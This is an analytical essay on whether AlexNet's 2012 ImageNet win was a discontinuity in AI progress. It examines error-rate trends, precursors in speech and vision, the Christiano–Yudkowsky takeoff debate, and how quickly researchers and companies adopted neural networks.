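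Most winning entries averaged several networks, but the later gains don't seem to have come from averaging more of them. A single AlexNet network had an error of 18.2%, and AI Impacts, in its page on human performance, quotes 4.49% for a single network in 2015. That is about 0.67 halvings of the error a year, almost the same as the 0.65 in 2012.

The contest's other long-running task, localisation, gives some support too. A program has to name an object and draw a box around it, and the answer counts only if the box overlaps the true one by more than half. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the winning error was 42.5% in 2011, 34.2% in 2012, 30.0% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014, counting only entries that used the contest's own training data. The error fell by 20% in 2012, AlexNet's year, then by 12% and 16% in the next two years. The 2012 gain was the biggest, but the error kept falling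 at more than half that rate. The task began in 2011 with just two entries, so there is no earlier trend to compare with.

The slowdown after 2015 is harder to interpret because the error was approaching a level at which faults in the test itself start to matter. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or about 0.3%. Mislabeling at that rate hardly affects an error of 16.4%, but it could account for as much as a seventh of an error of 2.25%. The logarithm and the reciprocal are least reliable at this level because they give a lot of weight to small differences.

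AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found a similar ambiguity in land speed records. The records contain no discontinuity of more than ten years if one compares each with a single line through all of them, but they contain four, of between 12 and 25 years, if one treats them as several separate lines. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the yearly increase in the record went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. That change is obvious however one draws the lines, but whether any particular car made a "jump" depends on where one thinks the old trend ended.

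### Which verdicts hold on every scale

On all three error scales, AlexNet's gain was between 3.9 and 6.7 times the gain of the year before, and the gains of 2013, 2014 and 2015 were each larger than the gain of 2011. So progress sped up in 2012 and stayed faster than in 2011 for at least three more years. This comparison again relies on a single year before AlexNet, and 2011 may have been unusually slow.

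It is also fairly safe to say that AlexNet was not a "large" discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, meaning at least a hundred years of progress. Even measured by the reciprocal of the error rate, it would qualify only if the 2011 winner had an error rate of about 28.0%, almost no improvement on 2010. Someone who believes that hand-designed methods had completely stopped improving could reject this, since at a rate of zero no number of years would have produced AlexNet. But in that case measuring the jump in years is no longer useful, and it would be better to say that the error fell by 36% in one contest.

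The claim that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead is less robust. It holds on all three scales with the official scores, but it fails if the 2011 score changes by about a point or if AlexNet is compared only with hand-designed methods. The claim that 2012 was a change of slope with no extra jump holds for the logarithm but not for the raw percentage. I think the logarithm is the better guide for the reasons above, so the steeper slope seems the more important fact.

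That reading fits Christiano's view fairly well. When a faster-improving method overtakes an older one, the best score starts to improve faster but doesn't necessarily jump. His view also implies that neural networks were already close behind, but this can't be checked from the winning scores, which cover only the best entry each year.

### Other benchmarks and other tasks

The ImageNet series has only two points before 2012, so a longer series would give a better estimate of the earlier rate of progress. The obvious candidate is PASCAL VOC, which began in 2005. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reviews its results from 2008 to 2012. But VOC was a much smaller test, and its organisers scored entries by average precision, which combines how many of the objects a program finds with how many of its claims are correct, so we can't simply add its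 scores to the ImageNet series. The review also ends in 2012, the year of AlexNet, so it cannot show whether the slope changed afterward.

Object detection, in which a program must find every object of certain kinds in a picture, shows a pattern similar to ImageNet's. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* describes detection accuracy that hardly changed for years, then began to rise in 2012 or 2013. In the ImageNet contest's own detection task, the winning entry's average precision rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014.

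That near-doubling overstates how much the methods improved. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that the training set grew between the two years and that the 2014 winner also used additional data. They separate the effects of data and methods for one team, from the University of Amsterdam. Its 2013 system improved from 22.6% to 26.3% just from training on the larger 2014 set. Its improved 2014 system reached 32.0% on that same set. So about 40% of the team's gain came from extra data and about 60% from better methods.

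For tasks other than vision, the widest comparison is srconstantin's, from January 2017. She plotted results over time for about ten kinds of task and asked whether deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, had improved on the earlier trend. She judged this mostly by looking at the charts and did not calculate how many years of progress each jump represented, so her conclusions are rougher than AI Impacts'.

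Speech recognition is the only task besides image recognition where she found a clear break. Error rates on recorded conversation had been levelling off well above 10%. They dropped abruptly in 2011, when researchers combined deep networks with the statistical models that speech systems already used. By 2016 Microsoft had reached a word error rate of 6.3% on a standard set of telephone calls. The break came a year before AlexNet, so the 2012 contest cannot have caused it.

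She found nothing comparable on language tasks. Accuracy at choosing the right sentence to answer a question had risen steadily with one jump around 2006, long before anyone used neural networks for the task, and the networks that arrived in 2014 did not beat the trend. The best system for recognising paraphrases did not use deep learning. For machine translation, the usual automatic score showed no obvious gain from neural networks, but human judges rated Google's new neural system 60% to 87% better than its old one. Whether 2016 looks like a breakthrough year in translation therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

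She found similarly smooth progress in games. The largest break she saw in computer chess came in 2008, from a program that used no deep learning, and she attributed it to faster hardware. AI Impacts later found no discontinuity of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018. For Go, srconstantin cites the AI researcher Miles Brundage, who argued that AlphaGo was not very surprising given how much more hardware, data and effort had gone into it.

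She guessed that deep learning might be best suited to sights and sounds, because convolutional networks seem to resemble the parts of the brain that process the senses. The Transformer was published a few months later, and language later became the area where neural networks attracted the most attention, so her guess has not held up as a claim about limits. Her comparison is still useful for 2011 to 2016, when the same family of methods produced sharp breaks in two fields and left others roughly on trend. Whether deep learning seemed sudden or gradual to a person would have depended a lot on which field they worked in.

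In her follow-up on six other image benchmarks, srconstantin found that the negative logarithm of the error rose over time on nearly all of them, in some cases along a clear straight line. But most of the results she plotted already used deep learning, so the charts show steady progress after the switch and provide little evidence about the switch itself. The possible exception to the rising trend was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which the best systems of 1998 were already convolutional networks and got only 0.7% to 0.8% of the digits wrong.

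She also questioned whether the breaks from trend in image and speech recognition were any larger than the extra processing power would have produced, a doubt that applies to every estimate of the jump in years of progress. A trend over time reflects both better ideas and more computation, so if a team suddenly uses far more computation than its rivals, its result will look like a jump even if it is exactly on trend for the amount of computation used.

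## Whether the jump had precursors that people could see

Christiano's theory implies that neural networks were catching up before 2012, but checking this requires looking beyond the winning scores. In the comments on a conversation he and Yudkowsky published in 2021, Christiano wrote that a new method is usually worse than the established one at first and takes work to catch up. In small areas, he wrote, nobody pays attention until the new method takes the lead, but in big areas people usually notice well before that and invest a significant fraction of what the established method receives. He thought this was true of solar power, fusion, digital computers, self-driving cars, early automobiles and deep learning.

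If Christiano is right, a careful observer can draw a smooth curve for each method and estimate when the two will cross. He did not mention ImageNet, though, and the crossover he expected for deep learning was still to come. He called deep learning "currently useless for virtually all tasks" and expected it to overtake humans and other software fairly soon across a huge range of important work. Applying his account to 2012 therefore goes beyond what he wrote, but it is a reasonable test because a new method did overtake an old one on ImageNet.

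### Two smooth curves

Suppose an established method gets 30% of images wrong in year 0 and makes 5% fewer mistakes each year. A new method starts out much worse, at 80% wrong, but makes 25% fewer mistakes each year. The two are equal when $30\times0.95^{t}=80\times0.75^{t}$, so

$$t=\frac{\ln(80/30)}{\ln(0.95/0.75)}\approx 4.1\ \text{years}$$

| Year | Established method | New method | Best score | Fall in best score |
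|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% | |
| 1 | 28.5% | 60.0% | 28.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 45.0% | 27.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 25.7% | 33.8% | 25.7% | 5% |
| 4 | 24.4% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 22% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 25% |

Neither method did anything unusual in year 5, but someone who follows only the best score sees it fall slowly for four years and then drop by 22%. On the logarithmic scale, that drop equals almost five years of the earlier progress, about the same as AlexNet's gain. An observer with both columns could have seen by year 3 that the new method made only a third more mistakes than the old one and was cutting its mistakes by a quarter every year.

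If the builders of the new method publish no scores until year 6, the best published score then falls from 23.2% to 14.2%, a relative drop of 39%, compared with 36% for AlexNet. Both curves are as smooth as before, but the published record jumps because the new method's first score appears almost two years after the curves cross.

When a smoothly improving new method overtakes a smoothly improving old one, the best result starts to improve faster. It jumps only if nobody has tested the new method on the same task earlier. ImageNet seems roughly to fit that condition, since none of the leading entries in 2010 or 2011 was a neural network.

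The later scores allow a guess at how neural networks would have done in 2010 and 2011. From 2012 to 2015 the winning error rate fell by about 0.73 halvings a year. If progress before AlexNet's 16.4% had been equally fast, neural networks would have had error rates of about 45% in 2010 and 27% in 2011, compared with 28.2% and 25.8% for the actual winners. They would have been far behind in 2010 and almost level a year later, as Christiano would expect.

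That rate comes from years when most of the field was working on neural networks. Only a handful of people were doing so before 2012, so progress was presumably slower then. Slower progress toward 16.4% implies a lower error rate in the years before. At half the rate, a neural network would have scored about 21% in 2011 and won the contest easily. In that case, neural networks had already overtaken other methods by 2011, but the contest didn't show it because nobody had entered one.

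### Neural networks that won earlier contests

Neural networks were already winning on smaller image tasks before 2012. Many of the wins came from IDSIA, an AI institute in southern Switzerland. In January 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues described convolutional networks trained on graphics cards in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. They reported the best published error rates on three standard tests: 0.35% on the MNIST digits, 2.53% on NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The networks learned their own image features, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones.

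Later in 2011 the group won a contest on recognising German traffic signs. The qualifying round was very close. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history of the field by the group's leader, Jürgen Schmidhuber, his team had an error rate of 1.02% and Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun had 1.03%. Sermanet and LeCun were also using convolutional networks, judging by the title of their paper, which is cited in the IDSIA group's *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012). The margins were much larger in the final. Another of Schmidhuber's histories, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), puts the winning system's error rate at half the human rate, a third of the closest rival network's, and a sixth of that of the best method without a neural network.

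In 2012 the group won two more contests, one on finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue and one on tracing the outlines of neurons. Schmidhuber counts eight international contest wins for his team since 2009. He has long argued that others get too much credit for deep learning, but the contests were public and the organisers held the test data. He concedes that traffic signs are a highly restricted domain and that children are still much better at recognising patterns in general.

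CIFAR-10 is the closest of these tests to ImageNet because it uses ordinary photographs, though very small ones. By February 2012, the IDSIA group had cut its error on CIFAR-10 from 19.5% to 11.2% by averaging several networks. That is about 0.8 halvings in thirteen months, close to the pace at which the winning ImageNet error fell after 2012. Two scores from one group are weak evidence of a trend, but anyone looking for a second curve could have found the start of one here.

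On larger photographs, the evidence favored hand-designed features for longer. In *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, LeCun and colleagues (2009) tested convolutional networks on Caltech-101, which gave them about 30 training photographs for each of 101 categories. Their best network classified just over 65% of the test images correctly. In *Linear Spatial Pyramid Matching Using Sparse Coding for Image Classification*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2009) reached 73% with a better way of pooling SIFT descriptors. A vision researcher comparing the two results had a sensible reason to stay with hand-designed features.

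The comparison was misleading in hindsight because 30 photographs per category are too few to train a network with many weights, and ImageNet supplied about 1,200. But in 2009 the idea that more data would help such networks was still a hypothesis, and people could not have learned it from the graph of scores on photographs.

The first strong result on ImageNet itself came some months before the 2012 contest, in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012). The team, from Google and Stanford, trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores for three days, using unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. After further training on the full ImageNet collection, with more than 20,000 categories, the network labelled 15.8% of the images correctly, a 70% improvement on the best earlier result. This test had twenty times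 as many categories as the contest, so nobody could have predicted AlexNet's score from the result, but it did show that a big neural network could beat the established methods on this kind of picture.

### Speech recognition from 2009 to 2012

Speech recognition went through a similar change a little earlier. Established systems used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to score how well each short slice of sound matched each possible speech sound. A separate part then assembled the sounds into words. The new systems kept the second part and replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network.

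The first gains in speech recognition were small. In 2009 Hinton's group in Toronto got 23.0% of speech sounds wrong on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier system in their comparison. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft applied the same approach to recorded telephone calls. Their network got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for a well-tuned older system trained on the same data.

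*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) collected results from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. In each row of the table below, both systems had the same training data.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Older system | Deep network | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls (words wrong) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
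| Voice searches on Bing (sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos (words wrong) | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news (words wrong) | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The gains on the last two tasks look like ordinary progress, but the gain on telephone calls is nearly as large as AlexNet's. While arguing with Christiano about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play, Yudkowsky said that a difference in scores means little and that it is more useful to ask how much more data or computation the previous best method would need to catch up. In Hinton and colleagues' figures for telephone calls, the older system reached 18.6% error when trained on 2,000 hours of speech, so switching to the network helped about as much as having six and a half times the data.

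Speech fits Christiano's account better than vision does. The new method matched the established one on a small task in 2009, and by 2012 three of the largest technology companies had teams working on it. Seide, Li and Yu presented their result more than a year before AlexNet won. Hinton's group was behind the changes in both fields, so anyone who followed that laboratory had particularly good warning.

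Yudkowsky thinks some precursors never appear on a graph of scores. His example is the Restricted Boltzmann Machine, a simple two-layer network. From 2006, researchers trained several of these one after another, stacked them, and used the stack as the starting point for training a deep network. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says this probably made little visible difference at the time, but that it got many people thinking about what makes deep networks trainable, which led to better neurons and better starting weights. Christiano doubts that it was historically important. Yudkowsky admits that he is relying on what he saw from the edge of the field rather than on a detailed history.

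Hinton's early speech networks started from stacked Boltzmann machines, but IDSIA's researchers and AlexNet's builders trained their networks directly on labelled examples with backpropagation. If pretraining with Boltzmann machines mattered for vision, it did so by changing what people tried.

### Cheaper computation

Computing power was the precursor with the longest and smoothest record. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, examined 470 graphics cards from 2006 to 2021 and found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it grew roughly fivefold in the six years before AlexNet.

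One method can gain abruptly even while the price of computation falls gradually. Neural networks spend most of their training time on simple multiplications that a graphics card can do in parallel. Cireşan and colleagues found that their code ran large networks up to 60 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. The true advantage was probably smaller, because programmers rarely tune the slower version as carefully. If computation per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would take almost fifteen years to become 60 times cheaper. A team that rewrote its network for graphics cards got the speed-up as soon as the code worked. Systems with hand-designed descriptors could use graphics cards too, but their builders had less to gain from more computation.

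Part of AlexNet's lead may come from a speed-up that had been available to everyone for several years but that few vision researchers had used. This bears on srconstantin's doubt that the breaks from trend were any larger than the extra processing power would explain. The card Krizhevsky used went on sale in November 2010, early enough for the 2011 contest. A team in 2011 would have had the hardware to build AlexNet but not dropout, which Hinton's group introduced only in 2012.

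### Whether vision researchers invested before the crossover

The events of 2012 fit badly with Christiano's claim about attention and money. The three teams that finished behind AlexNet all used hand-designed descriptors, and nobody had put "a significant fraction" of the field's effort into neural networks for large photographs. Only a few groups, such as LeCun's in New York, Schmidhuber's in Switzerland and Hinton's in Toronto, had tried them on images of any kind. The main exception was Google's project using 16,000 cores, which came from a new team at a company that wanted general-purpose learning systems and was not funded by the established vision laboratories.

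Christiano can answer that his claim was about big areas, and that image recognition in 2012 was a small one. He has ranked computer vision in 2014 as less crowded than language modelling in 2021, and vision in 2012 would rank lower still. This answer is fair, but if the 2012 jump falls under his exception for small areas, it does not support the rule that big areas invest early.

One commenter on the conversation objected that the theory's predictions depend heavily on where one draws the boundary of a field. In the Wright brothers' time, heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. AlexNet raises the same problem, because image recognition was crowded but work on neural networks for large photographs was not. Christiano replied that he is surprised when an uncrowded technology rapidly overtakes the best existing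 one at something people care a lot about, though he said this sometimes happens and accounts for a minority of progress.

Yudkowsky argues that such neglect might be normal. Humans could not outrun a cheetah until very late in their history, when they had accumulated enough general intelligence to build vehicles. He imagines an economy built around running, where investors would have put their money into cheetahs with better muscles and tendons. If they had copied another species, they would have chosen the falcon, and they would have ignored humans almost until the first car. Similarly, a vision researcher in 2009 who wanted a better score on photographs would have improved the descriptors, as Yang, Yu and colleagues did.

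Christiano's main reply is that even mediocre versions of powerful AI would attract money by speeding up research. This doesn't apply to 2012, because a 2010 image classifier couldn't help researchers design the next one.

### New ideas and the slope of progress

The same commenter made a different objection to Christiano's picture of two visible curves. Some progress comes from incremental improvement and some from qualitatively new ideas, the commenter argued, and the new ideas are much harder to predict. A new idea need not make the graph jump. Making it run well takes a lot of detailed work, so the first version is often only slightly better than the best existing system. The rate of improvement changes afterwards, so the level $f(t)$ stays continuous while its derivative $f'(t)$ is discontinuous.

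If this is right, extrapolating a trend past the arrival of a new idea tends to fail, even though no point on the graph looks like a jump. It would also mean that new ideas may account for a large part of all progress, although the graph looks smooth almost everywhere. The commenter gave the start of the deep learning revolution as an example of such a "kink", which is one of the few direct appeals to this period in the debate.

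Christiano accepted most of this but disagreed about the starting point. He thought the first version of a new idea is usually worse than the best existing system, so people have time to watch it improve. The commenter answered that a technology has several crossovers as it goes from a theory to a demonstration, then to the best system in a laboratory, then to a commercial product. Deep learning might already have passed its laboratory crossover but not its commercial one. The commenter added that even a long period of visible improvement does not make a technology predictable far in advance. A technology that first appears next year will give some warning before it matters, but nobody can plot its progress today.

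Others doubt that new ideas change the rate of progress. Another participant had the impression that new ideas surprisingly often keep an existing exponential trend going. This person recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing Moore's Law as a series of S-curves, in which each new technique takes over as the last one runs out. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* similarly predicts that if language models stop improving, companies will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will most likely resume from where it stopped and at the same rate.

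The commenter's version is closest to what happened with ImageNet, since progress under the new method did not return to the old rate and the trend of 2010 and 2011 was a poor guide to 2015. But the commenter was wrong to expect the first version to be only slightly better, because AlexNet was far ahead when it first appeared.

The commenter suggested that software might behave like this because computers and operating systems already take care of many details, so getting from an idea to a working version takes less work than it does for a solar panel or a reactor. That fits the 2012 contest quite well, since the published dataset and ready-made scoring server saved much of the work that a company would otherwise have had to do.

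### Smooth performance and a broken lineage

A similar question came up in 2025. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that language models will not lead to general AI and that somebody will eventually find a different approach, possibly a slight change to the current design or something entirely new. Some commenters objected that progress usually accumulates from many small improvements. One pointed to a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 21 innovations had cut the training time by a factor of 15.

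Ruthenis answered that the critics were talking about smooth performance, while he was talking about the design of the machines. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. Today's best technology for a task developed from its ancestors in small steps, but those ancestors were often not the best technology of their own time. Cars developed from earlier machinery, not from the horse, which was the best personal transport until the car replaced it.

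A critic checked three of Ruthenis's examples and concluded that only rockets had clearly caused a jump in performance. Cars around 1910 were only a little better than horses, and the first mechanical refrigerators competed with natural ice and were not very good. To explain this pattern, Ruthenis guessed that new approaches start out promising in theory but very bad in practice, and that people tinker with prototypes until the technology is slightly better than what it replaces, at which point it reaches the market. If so, progress looks smooth partly because buyers switch at that point and never see the bad years.

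AlexNet did come from a different lineage than earlier winners, since it descends from LeCun's networks and not from SIFT and Fisher vectors. But performance was less smooth than Ruthenis's guess would suggest, because the new method arrived well ahead of its nearest rival. A company has a reason to launch a product as soon as it is marginally better than the competition, but the prize for a marginal win on ImageNet was small, and people who believed in neural networks had plenty of other tests to work on.

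Machine translation may have followed the same course. One critic of *A Bear Case* called it the best recent example of a break, because from 2014 neural systems replaced complicated hand-designed ones and quickly surpassed them. He thought such breaks had been rare in the ten years since, with most progress coming from many smaller improvements. Another critic estimated that the Transformer less than doubled the rate of improvement in language modelling. The change on ImageNet was much larger, so 2012 is a poor guide to how much a new method typically improves results.

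### How much warning there was

One defender of the continuous view gave a standard for judging the episode. In this account, a new technology starts out bad but improves faster than the existing one, and an outside observer who compares the two can predict at least three years ahead which will win. The three-year figure refers to AI that transforms the world, so applying it to a contest favors neither side.

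In the autumn of 2009, three years before AlexNet, an observer could have known that neural networks were best at handwritten digits, slightly ahead on a small speech task, and eight points behind on photographs. Those scores would not have justified a forecast that neural networks would dominate ImageNet in 2012, and ImageNet's first contest had not yet taken place.

The signs became much stronger in 2011, with the CIFAR-10 result in January and the traffic-sign and telephone-call results by August. The ImageNet scores alone gave no warning, but anyone following neural networks across all these tasks had between one and two years of warning that they might win on large photographs too, with no way to know by how much.

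Christiano is right that the new method had its own trend of improvement and that people could see parts of it before it overtook the old one, though the commenter is also right that the old method's trend did not help predict what came next. Yudkowsky's view gets some support from most vision researchers not acting on results that were already public. It gets less from the scores, since neural networks already worked on some kinds of images before they won. To foresee the change, someone had to know which neglected method to watch, and in 2009 the results on photographs were still a reason to watch a different one.

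## How quickly the field followed, and how long the winners stayed ahead

Neural networks won several smaller contests in 2011, but most vision researchers kept their existing methods. After a three-person team won the 2012 contest with a neural network, many of those researchers switched within about a year. The win is evidence about whether a small group can get far ahead, and the speed of the switch is evidence about how long such a group stays there, though people usually tell the two as one story.

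### One year in front

The Toronto group's public lead lasted until the next contest. ImageNet (2013) released the results on 14 November 2013, a little over a year after AlexNet's win. Nine of the 18 teams in the classification task had beaten AlexNet's 16.4% error rate without using outside images.

A different organisation won in each of the next three years. Matthew Zeiler of New York University won in 2013 under his company's name, Clarifai. Google won in 2014 with a network called GoogLeNet, and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia won in 2015. The table below shows what percentage more mistakes the runner-up made than the winner in each of the first five contests.

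| Year | Winner | Runner-up | Extra mistakes by the runner-up (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Xerox | 20% |
| 2011 | Xerox | University of Amsterdam | 20% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | University of Tokyo | 60% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | National University of Singapore | 10% |
| 2014 | Google | University of Oxford | 10% |

AlexNet won by about three times the usual margin, and later winners by half the usual margin. But sizeable leads were still possible once everyone was using neural networks. *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that Microsoft's 152-layer networks were 16% better than the runner-up at detecting objects and 27% better at locating them. In ImageNet's own results for 2015, Microsoft had the best detector for 194 of the 200 categories. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft beats Google, Intel, Tencent, and Qualcomm in image recognition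 competition*, Microsoft's competitors included some of the world's largest technology companies, so a handful of researchers could still pull ahead.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the Toronto team that won in 2012, did not enter a later contest. Russakovsky and colleagues do not list them among the teams for 2013 or 2014. Other teams beat their 2012 score, but by November 2013 the three were working with Google and may have had much better networks than the one they had published. The contest therefore shows that their lead in published results lasted about a year, but it cannot show how long a private lead might have lasted.

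### How the others caught up

ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) includes the contest teams' short descriptions of their methods. Many teams started directly from the Toronto group's work. Adobe's team based its system on the 2012 paper, enlarged the network and averaged six versions. The Singapore team, which came second, doubled the number of neurons in AlexNet's convolutional layers and thanked "Alex" for sharing the core code. A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security built its network on the graphics-card code that Krizhevsky had put online.

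A group at Berkeley rebuilt AlexNet as closely as it could and entered the copy. It left out one trick that altered the colours of the training images, and its single network got 19.2% wrong, about a point worse than a single network of the original. The group then released its code so that anyone could do the same. Amsterdam's team also trained networks modelled on AlexNet, and it submitted a separate version that ran on an iPhone 5s at two images per second. The phone version got 16.6% wrong, almost exactly AlexNet's winning score from the year before.

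A team without a large budget could also afford the equipment. Zeiler trained a network with 65 million parameters in ten days on one graphics card, and AlexNet had needed two.

Copying AlexNet's design did not guarantee its accuracy. Of the 16 teams that used convolutional networks in 2013, seven scored worse than AlexNet. One Microsoft team tried networks of up to about 120 million parameters, twice AlexNet's size, and its best entry got 21.7% wrong. The Chinese ministry's institute, which had chosen a small network that trained in two days, got 26.2% wrong, no better than the best hand-designed system of 2012. So some of the skill was not in the paper or the code, which fits Yudkowsky's remark that only DeepMind knew how to put AlphaFold 2's ingredients together. But within a year, nine teams had acquired enough of that skill to do at least as well as AlexNet.

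The Toronto group's short lead is a problem for anyone who uses 2012 as a small model of a local takeoff. The group got far ahead and then published its methods, and its rivals needed little else except a graphics card to catch up. But its members had academic reasons to publish. A company with a valuable secret might behave differently, so the short lead is weak evidence about groups that try to stay ahead.

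### The sale to Google

Companies responded even sooner than researchers did. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company called DNNresearch in 2012, and Hinton auctioned it that December. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) places the sale in a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. According to a 3M review of Metz's book *Genius Makers*, the bidding took place during the field's main machine learning conference. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was then independent, and Hinton accepted $44 million from Google.

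University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced the purchase on 12 March 2013, and AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported that Google had not disclosed the price. AFP described the company as a specialist in getting machines to understand what people are trying to say, and the student newspaper also presented it as a speech recognition company. Neural networks had already attracted commercial interest in speech by then, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole price to AlexNet.

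Still, $44 million is a lot for a company a few months old with three founders, and four companies were bidding for it about two months after the contest. On Christiano's theory, investment should arrive before a new method takes the lead, at least in areas people care about. Google had already done its own work on speech and ImageNet pictures, and The Varsity's *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013) reports that it had also put $600,000 into the Toronto group's research before the purchase. The $600,000 was early money, but it was about a seventieth of what Google paid after the contest.

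*Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars*, published by the Swiss university USI, reports that Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 for around 500 million dollars, and that Facebook had also been interested. That is more than eleven times the price of DNNresearch thirteen months earlier. DeepMind was a different and larger company, so the ratio is not a growth rate, but the sale and Facebook's interest show that big firms were now competing for people who could do this work.

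Hiring both spread the knowledge and concentrated it. Four of DeepMind's researchers had come from Schmidhuber's group. Google's winning 2014 team included Yangqing Jia, who had worked on Berkeley's open copy of AlexNet, and Pierre Sermanet, who had been on New York University's team with LeCun in 2013. Oxford was close behind Google that year, and Microsoft won the year after. Google in early 2014 could be cited as an example of one company absorbing a field's best people, but it did not then pull far ahead in the contest.

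Publication probably helped prevent a runaway lead. Hinton told The Varsity that the deal with Google allowed him and his students to work on whatever they liked and "to publish whenever and whatever we like".

### How many entries used neural networks

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody submitted a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and one team did in 2012. The results pages allow a count for later years. The table below covers the classification task and counts a team as using convolutional networks if any of its entries did.

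| Year | Teams | Teams using convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 0 |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 |
| 2013 | 18 | 16 |
| 2014 | 22 | 21 |

The two exceptions in 2013 were the University of Tokyo, which again used the Fisher vectors that had brought it second place in 2012, and a self-employed man working with a high-school student. The 2014 figure covers teams that used only the contest's own data, and it is slightly uncertain because ImageNet's page for that year describes some entries in only a few words. The likely exception, from the University of Isfahan, got 99.5% of the images wrong, no better than guessing.

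The share rose from one in six to eight in nine in a single year. Entropic Thoughts describes the same change and comments that new techniques rarely take over so quickly.

Much of the apparent switch to neural networks came from newcomers, and relatively little from established vision groups abandoning their older methods. Only four of the 18 teams in 2013 came from institutions that had entered the classification task under their own names before: IBM, Oxford, Amsterdam and Tokyo. Three of those four now used neural networks, two of them alongside older methods. The other 14 were new, and 13 of them used neural networks. Some of the newcomers, such as LeCun's group, had worked on such networks for decades but had not entered before, while others were complete beginners. Of the five teams that lost to AlexNet in 2012, Oxford and Amsterdam switched within a year and Tokyo took two years.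 The other two, from Xerox and the French institute INRIA, are absent from the 2013 list.

Some of the groups that switched did so while their old methods were still improving. The best 2013 entry without a neural network, another from Singapore, had an error rate of 22.4%, against 26.2% for the best such entry a year earlier. That was a bigger improvement than hand-designed methods had made over the previous two years. Extending their progress from 2010 to 2013 on the logarithmic scale, they would have reached AlexNet's score in about 2017, five years after AlexNet. The scores up to 2012 alone had implied a lag of thirteen years. This is only one entry, but it suggests that the old approach was still improving, though more slowly than neural networks.

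The switch took longer in object detection. When the contest added that task in 2013, Amsterdam won with hand-designed colour descriptors. Its system scored 19.2% average precision without a neural network and 22.6% in a run that used one to judge which objects were likely to be in the picture. A University of Toronto team that included none of AlexNet's builders relied on neural networks throughout and got 11.5%. An Illinois team testing how a network would do with minimal engineering got 1.0%. By the following year nearly every detection entry used convolutional networks, but researchers first had to work out how to combine them with methods for proposing where objects might be. They changed methods task by task, as they saw better results on each one.

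### Gradual progress and a sudden response

Yudkowsky makes an argument that fits this pattern of slow improvement followed by a rush. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he grants that one can find some step in any process that is "continuous on some level", but replies that the world can still do discontinuous things to people. His example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hijackers flew four large planes and killed 3,000 people. That did not require someone to have first flown a small plane into a building and killed 100. He says he would not be surprised if such an attack had happened, but that the world's response to the two was still plainly discontinuous, since newspapers did not run a story a tenth as big a year earlier.

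He applies the same idea to investment. A slightly worse AI may well come before an incredibly intelligent one, he says, but it may not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. Christiano's claim about precursors would then be true but make no practical difference.

In the 2012 case, the smaller event is IDSIA's win in the 2011 traffic-sign contest, after which the established vision laboratories carried on as before. AlexNet was a similar kind of network with a more impressive result, and within months companies were bidding for its makers. Yudkowsky did not draw this parallel himself, but it fits better than his own example in one respect, because we can count the response.

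A small model shows how steady progress can produce such a rush. Take again the two invented methods whose curves cross after about four years. Suppose each team switches once the new method's advantage exceeds its own cost of switching, and that these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8 percentage points. If $g(t)$ is the advantage in year $t$, the share of teams that have switched is

$$s(t)=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(t)}{8}\right)\right),\qquad g(t)=30\times0.95^{t}-80\times0.75^{t}$$

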